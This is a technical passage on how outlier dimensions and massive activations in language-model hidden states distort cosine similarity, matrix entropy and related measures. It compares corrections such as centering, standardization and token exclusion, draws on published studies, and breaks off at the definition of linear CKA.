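The coordinate that dominates XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180. The other coordinates average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large coordinate were exactly 180 on every token, it would add $180^2 = 32{,}400$ to each squared norm. The other 767 together would add about 460. Two tokens whose remaining coordinates have cosine $r$ would then have the overall cosine

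$$\frac{32{,}400 + 460\,r}{32{,}860} \approx 0.986 + 0.014\,r.$$

Even if the remaining 767 coordinates pointed in exactly opposite directions, the score would be 0.97, so they could only move it between 0.97 and 1.

The measured baseline at this layer is only 0.884, however, so the coordinate cannot be constant. For independently drawn pairs, the contribution of coordinate $i$ to $b$ is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x_i}{\|x\|}\right]\right)^2.$$

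Here the contribution is $0.973 \times 0.884 = 0.86$, so the average ratio of the coordinate to the norm is 0.93. A token with a value near 180 has a ratio of 0.99, and the average would fall to 0.93 if about 7% of tokens had values near zero. That percentage is an estimate from published averages, which other distributions would also fit, but it illustrates how one coordinate can control the ranking. Two tokens with values near 180 would have a cosine near 0.99. If one of them had a value near zero instead, the cosine would be near zero, and differences in the other coordinates could not make up for a gap that large.

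### Constant and variable outliers

A large constant coordinate acts like any other shared mean, and centering removes it. Without centering, it compresses the differences between pairs but roughly keeps their order if the norms are similar.

A coordinate with high variance distorts the score in a different way. Suppose one coordinate is +20 on half of the tokens and −20 on the rest, while the other coordinates together have norm 5 and, for a given pair, cosine $r$. Tokens with the same sign have a cosine of $0.94+0.06r$, and tokens with opposite signs have a cosine of $-0.94+0.06r$, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the signs match. The baseline does not reveal this problem because it is still about zero, and centering does not fix it because the coordinate's mean is already zero.

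Such a coordinate does not need to hold most of the variance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances $\sigma_i^2$, the dot product of two independent centered vectors has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(u\cdot v) = \sum_i \sigma_i^4.$$

Each coordinate contributes to the variance of the dot product in proportion to the square of its own variance. One coordinate with 100 times the variance of each of 767 others has 11.5% of the total variance, but it accounts for $10{,}000/10{,}767$, or 93%, of the variance in the dot product. In real hidden states, the other coordinates are unequal and correlated, which lowers this figure.

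*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate holds about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and describes this concentration as moderate. That description fits total variance, but a coordinate with 9% of the variance can still dominate a ranking by cosine similarity.

Both kinds of outlier appear in GPT-2's last layer. One coordinate supplies 76% of the baseline but is mostly constant, since cosines computed without it still explain 82% of the variation in the original cosines. The next two coordinates supply only 21% of the baseline, but removing them as well lowers the explained share to 23%.

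*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports a similar contrast between models. In E5-large, a model built for comparing texts, random sentences have a mean cosine of 0.70, but the largest coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance. E5-large is one of ten models for which no other simple metric improved on cosine by a useful margin. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mean cosine is lower, at 0.57, but the largest coordinate holds 15% of the variance, and other metrics did noticeably better than cosine. A high mean cosine between random sentences is therefore a poor guide to whether cosine ranks pairs well.

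### How position and punctuation become a shift

An outlier dimension often has an identifiable trigger. When Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinates, many had two separate peaks, one of which belonged to full stops or to the first token of the input. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, any two first tokens had a mean cosine above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11. Tokens elsewhere had mean cosines of 0.62 and 0.56. Unrelated words at the start of two texts therefore look almost identical. (Extreme values at single tokens, which the next section covers, contribute to this.)

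An invented example shows how punctuation can pass for a change in content. Suppose a coordinate is 60 on full stops and zero on all other tokens. A writer splits a text of 20-word sentences into five-word sentences, and a researcher mean-pools both versions. One token in 21 is a full stop in the first version and one in six in the second, so the pooled coordinate rises from 2.9 to 10. If the other pooled coordinates stay exactly the same and have norm 10, the cosine between the versions is

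$$\frac{100 + 2.9\times 10}{\sqrt{108.2}\,\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.87.$$

The researcher would report a drift of 0.13, and all of it would come from punctuation.

Change in a coordinate that follows token position is easier to mistake for a real change in representation, because it is gradual. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) identifies coordinates whose values change steadily with the token's position. In perturbation experiments, these coordinates depended mainly on the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones, and less on the explicit position signal.

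Suppose such a coordinate grows by 4 every 100 tokens, while the rest of the vector has norm 20 and never changes. The same word then has a cosine of 0.98 with itself at positions 100 and 200, but only 0.65 at positions 100 and 900. A plot of cosine against the gap between positions would show a smooth decline that looks much like slow semantic drift.

### Dependence on the coordinate basis

These outliers depend on the choice of coordinates. Applying the same rotation to every hidden state changes the coordinates but preserves all norms, distances and cosines. A random rotation would spread XLNet's value of 180 over all 768 coordinates, with a typical size of $180/\sqrt{768} \approx 6.5$ in each. No coordinate would stand out, but every cosine would be just as distorted as before.

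In theory, no basis of a transformer's residual stream is special, because every component reads from the stream and writes to it through matrices that could absorb a rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated why the outliers nevertheless line up with single coordinates. At a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter test model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded an absolute value of 6 somewhere in a test batch.

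They tracked the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardized values, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are common. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a hidden state should have a kurtosis of about 3. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the hidden states.

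Elhage and colleagues then ruled out causes one at a time:

- They replaced layer normalization with a version that treats all directions equally, and the outliers remained.
- They rotated the model's weights, which barely changed a test loss of about 3.02, so the finished model does not need its original basis.
- They trained a model with one fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original and had no outlier coordinates in the residual stream, but they reappeared in the basis in which the layers computed.
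- They trained another model with a different rotation at every connection, and the heavy tails almost vanished everywhere.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so gives the coordinate axes a special role. Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional.

Later experiments support it. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which computes Adam's scaling in a rotated basis, and reports that it effectively eliminates outlier activations. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also finds lower kurtosis with rotated versions of Adam and AdaFactor, a related algorithm. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that rotating the coordinates of a small matrix-fitting problem changed Adam's solution by about a third of its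 size, while plain gradient descent's solution stayed the same up to rounding error.

Adam explains why a large direction lines up with a coordinate, but not why it exists. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training*, the rotated algorithms produced higher correlations between the representations of different inputs, even though they lowered kurtosis. A model without outlier dimensions can therefore still have a high baseline cosine similarity.

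This also limits one of Timkey and van Schijndel's conclusions. They argue that anisotropy is an artifact of a few coordinates and not a global property of the space, because the coordinates contribute so unequally to $b$. In a rotated XLNet, the contributions would be nearly equal, so by the same reasoning the anisotropy would count as global, even though every cosine would be unchanged. Their finding about variability holds up better, because a few directions in these layers determine which pairs look similar in any basis.

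### Comparing the corrections

Corrections that work on single coordinates succeed only because the outliers line up with the axes:

| Correction | Constant outlier | High-variance outlier | Needs a reference pool | Works after a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | removes it | leaves it | yes | yes |
| Deleting coordinates | removes it | removes it | yes | no |
| Standardization | removes it | gives it ordinary weight | yes | only the centering step |
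| Removing the top principal components | removes it | removes it | yes | yes |
| Rank correlation | limits it | limits it | no | no |
| L1 (Manhattan) distance | ignores it | reduces it | no | no |

Principal components are the directions of greatest variance in a set of centered vectors. They rotate along with the data, so removing the top few works in any basis. Standardization depends on the basis, because after a random rotation all coordinates have nearly the same variance, and dividing by their standard deviations mostly rescales the whole space.

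#### Deletion

Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements of self-similarity, the cosine between uses of one word in different contexts. With all coordinates included, uses of the same word in the later layers of GPT-2 and XLNet looked no more alike than random words. After the top five coordinates were deleted, uses of the same word were clearly more alike than random words at every layer. This confirms that the extreme context-specificity of GPT-2's last layer was an artifact. Adler and colleagues' variance measurements are compatible with this result, since they show same-token similarity declining with depth but staying above zero.

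#### Standardization

Standardization replaces each coordinate $x_i$ with $(x_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its mean and standard deviation over a reference pool. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether standardization makes cosine more meaningful, using four datasets with a total of 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. They represented each word by its average hidden state over 200 to 500 sentences and correlated the cosines with the human ratings.

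Standardization helped most, improving the correlation with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centering alone helped substantially in most cases but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three high-variance coordinates still controlled the ranking. Centering and then removing the top seven principal components generally worked, but correlations remained poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. After standardization, the last layers agreed with the human ratings about as well as the middle layers did. The loss of word meaning that several earlier studies had reported in the last layers was therefore largely an artifact of the score.

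Human ratings are a better criterion than a low baseline, since any method that flattens the space lowers the baseline. But the averages over hundreds of sentences describe words in general, so the test does not show that standardized cosine is good at detecting a change between two particular contexts.

Extreme values in the reference pool can also distort the standard deviations. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary tokens but takes the value 1,000 on one token in 128. Its overall standard deviation is then 88, and dividing by it removes nearly all of the coordinate's variation among ordinary tokens.

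*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) notes that standardization removes the positive bias from cosines but leaves them concentrated near zero, where they are hard to tell apart. The cosine between unrelated vectors with $d$ independent coordinates typically has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.04 for 768 coordinates. A standardized cosine of 0.2 may therefore indicate strong similarity.

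#### Rank and L1 metrics

A rank correlation compares the order of the coordinates instead of their values, so the largest coordinate gets the top rank whether its value is 18 or 180. For vectors with $d$ coordinates, that coordinate can contribute at most about $3/d$ to the score, or 0.004 in XLNet.

L1 distance adds up absolute differences, while Euclidean distance is based on squared differences. If two XLNet tokens differ by 50 in the large coordinate and by typical random amounts in the others, that coordinate makes up about 73% of the squared Euclidean distance but only 7% of the L1 distance.

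Parupudi compared 19 such metrics on 19 text encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs labeled for similarity, paraphrase or inference. In the ten encoders whose largest coordinate held less than 1% of the variance, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.001 in correlation with the labels. In the other nine, the advantage averaged 0.055. Rank correlation by itself gained 0.053 over cosine in those nine, L1 distance gained 0.028, and Euclidean distance was slightly worse than cosine. In GPT-2, the most extreme case, one coordinate held 41% of the variance, random sentences had a mean cosine of 0.996, and the best alternative gained 0.148.

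Parupudi also removed the top ten principal components. In the nine concentrated encoders, this raised the correlation of cosine with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417, a larger gain than the 0.055 from changing the metric. It also shrank the other metrics' advantage over cosine by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%, so the loss of ten dimensions does not explain the result. In the other ten encoders, removing the top components lowered the correlation by 0.014 because the leading directions there carried useful information.

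Rank and L1 metrics are most useful when a researcher has only a few vectors and no reference pool. With a good pool, changing the space seems to work better, both in Parupudi's experiment and in the human-rating test, where rank correlation often did worse than standardization.

#### Checking a result with and without standardization

Researchers can also report a result both ways, as Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did in *Everyone Was Right*, a study of words that serve as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk". For each of 78 words, they averaged the hidden states separately for noun and verb uses. They then split each average into four parts: a common mean, a word effect, a class effect shared by all nouns or all verbs, and an interaction specific to that word in that class.

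In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, the interaction made up 0.242 of the structure with standardization and 0.238 without it, so the main claim, that models store something specific to "walk" as a verb, does not depend on the outliers. The class effect rose from 0.086 with standardization to 0.124 without it.

Standardization has the largest effect on the share of the word effect that lies along the class direction, raising it from 0.0055 to 0.0234. A random direction would capture about 0.0005, so the share rises from 11 times chance to nearly 50 times. Both values are small, but the difference matters for the claim that word and class occupy almost separate directions. Standardization changed hardly anything in three models with a much smaller training corpus.

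It is unclear which class effect is more faithful. Houghton and colleagues also measured the effect after applying the matrix that turns hidden states into word scores, and the class share there was 0.135 in Pythia 1.4B. This is closer to the raw value than to the standardized one, so the outlier dimensions may carry class information that the model uses. The evidence is only suggestive, because the class share also roughly doubled at this step in the smaller-corpus models, where outliers have little effect.

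### What outlier dimensions do in the model

All corrections that shrink an outlier dimension assume that it contributes little to the property under study. Timkey and van Schijndel defended this assumption with an ablation. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers of each model and measured how much the predictions changed, using the KL divergence between the probability distributions before and after, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and outlier dimensions often mattered more than ordinary ones, though far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

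Timkey and van Schijndel's method of zeroing a coordinate leaves some of its influence in place. They zeroed it through the learned gain and bias of the normalization step, which act after the vector has been divided by its overall scale. In a model like GPT-2, which normalizes the input to each block, a large coordinate still affects every other coordinate through that divisor. Adler and colleagues describe the same coupling when they predict average hidden states from layer to layer. A small relative error in an outlier dimension disturbs all the others at the next step. They prevent this by fixing the outlier dimensions at the values measured on their corpus, which they call a modest correction.

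Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, raised a more serious objection by zeroing the outliers together. They ran 50,000 passages through eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a last-layer coordinate as an outlier if, on at least half the passages, its value was among the largest 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers.

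Zeroing these few coordinates lowered next-word prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12b and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14b. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates changed accuracy by no more than 0.1%. The earlier ablation could have missed such an effect because it removed one coordinate at a time, but it also used older and smaller models, which could explain the difference too.

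Without the outliers, Pythia-12b predicted 11,116 different words instead of 7,504. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outliers, it predicted 195 different words, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. They conclude that outlier dimensions implement a simple heuristic of favoring frequent words. The outliers raise the score of "the" about as much when the model predicts "States" as when it predicts "the", so the other coordinates have to outweigh them for the model to predict "States".

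The finding does not hold for every model. Accuracy barely changed in OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, and StableLM-12b lost accuracy without showing the same preference for frequent words. The finding also applies only to the last layer, because most of the outlier dimensions there are not outliers in earlier layers.

For distance measurements, it matters whether the model uses the constant part of these coordinates or their variation. Zeroing the coordinates removes both. If the outliers mainly add a fixed bonus for frequent words, as Macocco and colleagues argue, a researcher who compares contexts within one model can subtract that bonus and lose little. Fixing the coordinates at their means instead of at zero would test this directly. Some of the variation seems informative, because the values of many outliers in Pythia-12b correlate with the frequency of the predicted word. Deleting these outliers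 could hide a real difference between contexts that call for a common word and those that call for a rare one.

The risk is greater in comparisons between versions of a model. Pythia-12b had 7 outlier dimensions after 2,000 training steps and 38 after 4,000. Zeroing them made no difference to accuracy at step 2,000, but lowered it by 0.4 percentage points at step 4,000 and by 5.4 points at step 64,000. In that period, the model's preference for frequent words shifted into a few coordinates. Deleting the outliers before comparing these checkpoints, or standardizing each checkpoint separately, would remove much of the evidence of that change.

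## A few tokens with extreme activations

Outlier dimensions are large on most tokens, so corrections for them work on coordinates. A massive activation is a single extreme value in one coordinate of one token's hidden state. Because that token can outweigh the rest of the text, corrections for massive activations have to start from tokens.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. They also looked for outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 13B, which they defined as coordinates whose magnitude exceeded 6 on more than 6% of tokens and in more than 25% of layers, in over 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them held a massive activation.

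Variance does not distinguish outlier dimensions from extreme activations on a few tokens. In a pool of short passages, a coordinate that is extreme only on first tokens also has a high variance. Some of the two-peaked coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found, with one peak for first tokens, may be of this kind. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to count the tokens that have the large value.

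### Affected tokens and sizes

The affected tokens differ between models, as these three from Sun, Chen and colleagues illustrate:

| Model | Tokens with massive activations | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | first token only | 1,264 | 0.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | first token, and the first full stop or newline | 2,622 | 0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | first token, punctuation, and some words such as "and" and "of" | 7,100 | 0.3 |

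GPT-2 follows the pattern of Llama 2 13B. Mistral 7B, Phi-2 and Llama 2 70B follow the pattern of Mixtral. Values in Llama 2 70B can exceed 15,000. Each of the three models in the table has all its massive activations in just two coordinates.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports a largest activation of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B, where that model's activations peak. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found massive activations in Llama-3-8B too, but Li and Subramani's sample probably never included them. They recorded hidden states only at the nouns, verbs and adjectives they were studying, and Llama's extreme values sit on a special start token that its tokenizer puts before the text. Qwen models add no start token by default, so the first word of a sentence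 takes the extreme values, and it enters the sample whenever it is one of the words under study.

OLMo-2-7B also stays at 30 to 40 in Li and Subramani's measurements. Here the low value seems to reflect the model itself, because *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports no massive activations even with the start token included.

### How the values arise, persist and disappear

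Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the extreme values through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (a block is a layer's attention step or its feed-forward network) add them to the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B this is the feed-forward network of layer 2, and in Qwen3 8B that of layer 7. The middle layers hardly change the values, since their updates to the affected coordinates are usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so the values stay until one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B this happens in layer 31 of 32. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, observe the same cancellation in that model but describe it as gradual.

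The early feed-forward network works as a selective amplifier. For an affected coordinate $k$, its output is approximately

$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state, $s$ is a fixed trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$ and stay ordinary. All affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become extreme together, and the ratio between any two of them is $\lambda_k/\lambda_m$ whatever the token.

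First tokens line up with the trigger direction $s$ because they can attend only to themselves. This reduces the attention step to a fixed linear map, which turns almost any token toward $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item in first position, between 98.4% and 99.9% developed massive activations, depending on the model. The same items rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and newlines line up with $s$ in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

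The fixed ratios make affected tokens almost indistinguishable. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507, which gives the first token a norm of about 2,970. Even if the other 4,094 coordinates had a combined norm of 50 and pointed in exactly opposite directions for two such tokens, the tokens' cosine similarity would be 0.999. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that after layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state stayed nearly the same across the middle layers and across inputs from different tasks.

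Comparing first tokens across contexts or middle layers will therefore show almost no change, whatever happens in the rest of the text. Averaging over all tokens will overstate the change at the layers where the extreme values appear and disappear. Suppose that at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the first token of a text moves by about 3,000 units and the other 999 tokens move by 1 unit each. The average displacement is about 4 units, and three quarters of it comes from the first token.

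### One token in a thousand

Summaries that use squared norms are even more sensitive. Take a text of 1,000 tokens in which 999 hidden states have norm 1 and the first has norm 100. The first token's share of the total squared norm is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+999} = 0.909.$$

Many summaries of a text start from the matrix $X$ whose rows are the hidden states of its tokens. Its squared singular values $\sigma_j^2$ divide the total squared norm among orthogonal directions, beginning with the direction that captures the most. Matrix entropy measures how evenly they divide it:

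$$H = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}.$$

A low $H$ means that a few directions hold nearly everything, and $e^H$ (with natural logarithms) is an effective number of directions.

The top direction captures at least as much as the first token's own direction does. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, turn this into a lower bound,

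$$p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R},$$

where $M$ is the squared norm of the first token, $R$ is the sum of the other squared norms, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. Even with $\alpha=0$, the bound in the example is 0.909.

To see the effect on other summaries, suppose that the 999 ordinary tokens spread evenly over 500 directions, all orthogonal to the first token:

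| Summary of the text | With the first token | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top direction | 0.909 | 0.002 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the squared norm | 1 | 450 |
| Directions needed for 95% | 226 | 475 |
| Matrix entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.87 | 6.21 |
| Effective number of directions | 2.4 | 500 |

The ordinary tokens are the same in both columns. The jump from 1 direction at the 90% threshold to 226 at the 95% threshold is a useful warning sign, because it shows that one direction holds slightly more than 90% and the rest is spread across many others.

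Centering does not solve the problem, because the extreme token moves the mean by only 0.1. The token is still about 99.9 away from the mean, and the top principal component still points toward it. Having several such tokens does not raise the effective dimension much, since their hidden states point in nearly the same direction.

The distortion also depends on the number of tokens. With the same norms, the first token holds 99% of the squared norm in a text of 100 tokens and 50% in a text of 10,000, so short texts look more compressed than long ones. (A mean-pooled vector also changes with text length, because the average dilutes the extreme token.)

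### Attention sinks and compression valleys

In many models, matrix entropy falls steeply in the middle layers and recovers toward the end. Researchers call this a compression valley, and some have interpreted it as the model discarding irrelevant information. In the same layers, many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token even though it contributes little meaning, which makes it an attention sink.

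Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trace both attention sinks and the drop in matrix entropy to massive activations. They ran about 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems through six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. At each layer they measured the norm of the first token, the matrix entropy, and the share of heads with a sink, meaning heads in which the first token received at least 0.3 of the attention on average. In the early layers, the norm rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. At the same depth, entropy fell sharply and the share of heads with a sink rose close to 1 in some models. Changes in the norm from layer to layer had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the share of heads with a sink at the next layer. Models with 70 to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern, but they were tested on only one problem.

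In Gemma 7B, token norms are high from the start, and the valley forms because the other tokens' norms shrink, rather than because the first token's norm grows. The entropy still falls, as expected if it depends on the ratio of $M$ to $R$.

To test whether extreme activations cause compression and attention sinks, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward network's update to the first token at the layers where those activations arise. In Llama 3 8B, removing it at the first layer kept the first token's norm within twice that of the other tokens. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the sinks disappeared. (The plots label this entropy as normalized, but the text gives it in bits, so it is safest to compare the values only with each other.) In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, the extreme activations build up in more than one step. Removing one step weakened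 the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it. Pythia 410M still had attention sinks after all the steps were removed, so extreme activations are not the only cause of sinks.

### Whether the model compresses the text

The first token's extreme norm and the concentration of attention on it are real properties of the model, but it is much less clear that the representation of the text is compressed. In layers 5 to 15 of Pythia 410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the largest squared singular value, the first token's squared norm and the total squared norm of $X$ were approximately equal. The other tokens contribute almost nothing to the total, so the entropy barely reflects how they are arranged.

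When the first token is a fixed start token, it attends only to itself, so its hidden state is the same for every text and cannot represent any of them. Low entropy then reflects the size of that constant hidden state.

The removal experiment shows that massive activations cause the valley, but not whether the ordinary tokens are compressed too. Removing the extreme values takes the dominant row out of the calculation, but it also changes the attention pattern and therefore the hidden states of all later tokens. Running the intact model and leaving the first token out of $X$ would separate the two effects. The valley would be an artifact of the summary if it disappeared, while a smaller remaining valley would show how much the ordinary tokens are compressed.

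Li and Subramani's measurements come close to this test. They counted how many principal components explain a given share of the variance among the words in their sample. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, one or two components explained between 50% and 90% of it. In Llama-3-8B, where the sample probably excluded the start token, hundreds of components were needed to explain the same shares at every depth. Yet Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who included the start token, found a deep valley in Llama-3-8B. The comparison is imperfect because the first study pools words from many sentences and the second analyzes the tokens of one text at a time. Still, it suggests that much of the valley in Llama comes from the start token.

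A few sentence-initial words could explain the collapse in Qwen2.5 in the same way. If one in every 50 sampled words had 100 times the norm of the others, it would account for 99.5% of the total squared norm.

Grammatical information also remained accessible despite the collapse. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear classifier still identified a word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 97.4% in Llama-3-8B. Li and Subramani also tested steering, which shifts hidden states to change a property. It changed the classifier's answer in 98% to 100% of cases at all depths in most models, and the main exception was DeBERTa-v3-Large, which compresses gradually. These results do not support their abstract's claim that steering works less well in strongly compressed layers.

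Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that compression explains why middle layers do best on embedding tasks, such as retrieval and classification. In their tests, performance on 32 such tasks peaked between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, roughly where entropy is low. But this shows only that the two occur at similar depths, and the low entropy may come from the first token alone. Their claim that middle layers exchange less information between tokens is better supported because it is based on attention patterns. Attention spreads broadly in the early layers and becomes much more concentrated once the massive activations appear.

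### What the activations do in the model

Many models depend on the extreme token, although it carries little information about the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity became infinite, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average values instead left perplexity and accuracy almost unchanged, so the values have to be present, but the model makes little use of how they vary.

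Owen and colleagues repeated the test on a wider range of models. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text show how much the dependence varies:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

They found no clear indicator of which models would fail. The size of the model family doesn't predict this either, as the two Gemma 2 models show.

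Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases that the model stores on tokens with little meaning. An and colleagues argue that massive activations let attention heads scale their own output. Tokens with these activations have small value vectors (the vectors that attention copies to other positions), so a head that attends mainly to them adds little to the residual stream. The two accounts are compatible because the extreme values can stay constant while attention to those tokens varies with the context.

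Language models can learn without massive activations, although zeroing them in a trained model removes something its other weights rely on. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Adding another normalization step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8. Attention sinks remained about as common as before.

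Shi and colleagues weakened the activations by masking some coordinates of the normalized input to attention, which made the extreme token's direction less rigid. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 54.3% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 86.7% to 87.5% on a set of difficult science questions. The gains are small, but they show that the model does not need the activations at full strength.

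### Excluding the affected tokens

Because of these dependencies, the researcher has to exclude the affected tokens after the model has run. The researcher gives the model the full input, records all hidden states, and leaves those tokens out when calculating the distance, mean or entropy. The remaining hidden states are then the ones the model computed from the full input, including anything they received from the excluded tokens through attention.

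Removing the start token from the prompt may just move the extreme values to another token. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found that a start token in first position always triggered massive activations in the models they examined. When the start token was present, the first punctuation mark lost the massive activations it otherwise had. An ordinary first token did not always trigger them in Mistral 7B. The affected tokens therefore have to be identified separately for each model and prompt format, since a rule such as "drop the first token" can miss some of them.

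The usual definition of a massive activation is also too strict for this purpose. If one token in 1,000 has 30 times the norm of the others, it accounts for 47% of the total squared norm, even if none of its coordinates is 1,000 times the median. Reporting the largest share of the squared norm that any one token holds at each layer is more informative. To keep layers comparable, the researcher should exclude the same tokens at every layer, even where they look ordinary.

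The exclusion also applies to the reference pool for centering. In a pool of 128-token passages from Llama 2 7B, the first token's two largest values shift the mean vector by about 20 and −12 in their coordinates. If ordinary tokens are near zero in those coordinates, centering adds a shared direction instead of removing one, because it gives them all the same large offset in the opposite direction. Two unrelated tokens whose other coordinates have norm 10 and cosine zero would then have an overall cosine of 0.84.

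Researchers should report results both with and without the affected tokens. As a placebo comparison, they can drop the same number of random ordinary tokens, which should change the results little. Excluding a start token loses no information about the text, but excluding punctuation or words such as "and" might, because they come later and their hidden states may contain information from the context. If many such tokens are affected, rescaling every hidden state to norm 1 limits each token's influence without discarding the token, but removes any information in the norms.

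Comparisons between model versions need the same check, because the extreme values change during training. In Pythia 410M they emerge around training step 1,000, together with the valley, so checkpoints on either side of that step will seem to differ greatly in dimension. Later changes can be large too. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments, increasing the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it to 12,275, while perplexity rose only from 10.1 to 10.4.

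## Scores that compare whole sets of hidden states

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance only make sense for vectors with matching coordinates, which hidden states from separately trained models lack. Researchers instead give both models the same inputs and compare how the models arrange them. Most scores based on this comparison subtract the mean vector first, which removes the offset that raises ordinary cosines. Outlier dimensions and massive activations can still dominate the result.

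### When coordinates match

If you swap two coordinates of a model in every weight connected to them, its outputs don't change. The 17th coordinate of one model therefore has no special relation to the 17th coordinate of a model trained from different random weights, and the models may not have the same number of coordinates. The two models can still arrange inputs similarly. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, trained the same image classifier from two random starts and found similar patterns along the largest principal components.

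Layers within one transformer are an intermediate case. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the cosine between an input's hidden states at two layers shows how much the state's direction has changed. It does not show whether the later layer arranges the inputs differently, because a layer can change the directions but keep the arrangement by adding the same vector to every input or moving information to other coordinates.

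A base model and its fine-tuned version can usually be compared coordinate by coordinate, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and each coordinate tends to keep its role if those weights change only slightly. Long or aggressive training can break this correspondence.

### Four scores and what they ignore

Let the rows of $X$ be the hidden states of $n$ inputs (tokens or whole texts) in one model or layer, and let the rows of $Y$ be the hidden states of the same inputs in another. We subtract each set's mean vector from its rows.

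Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

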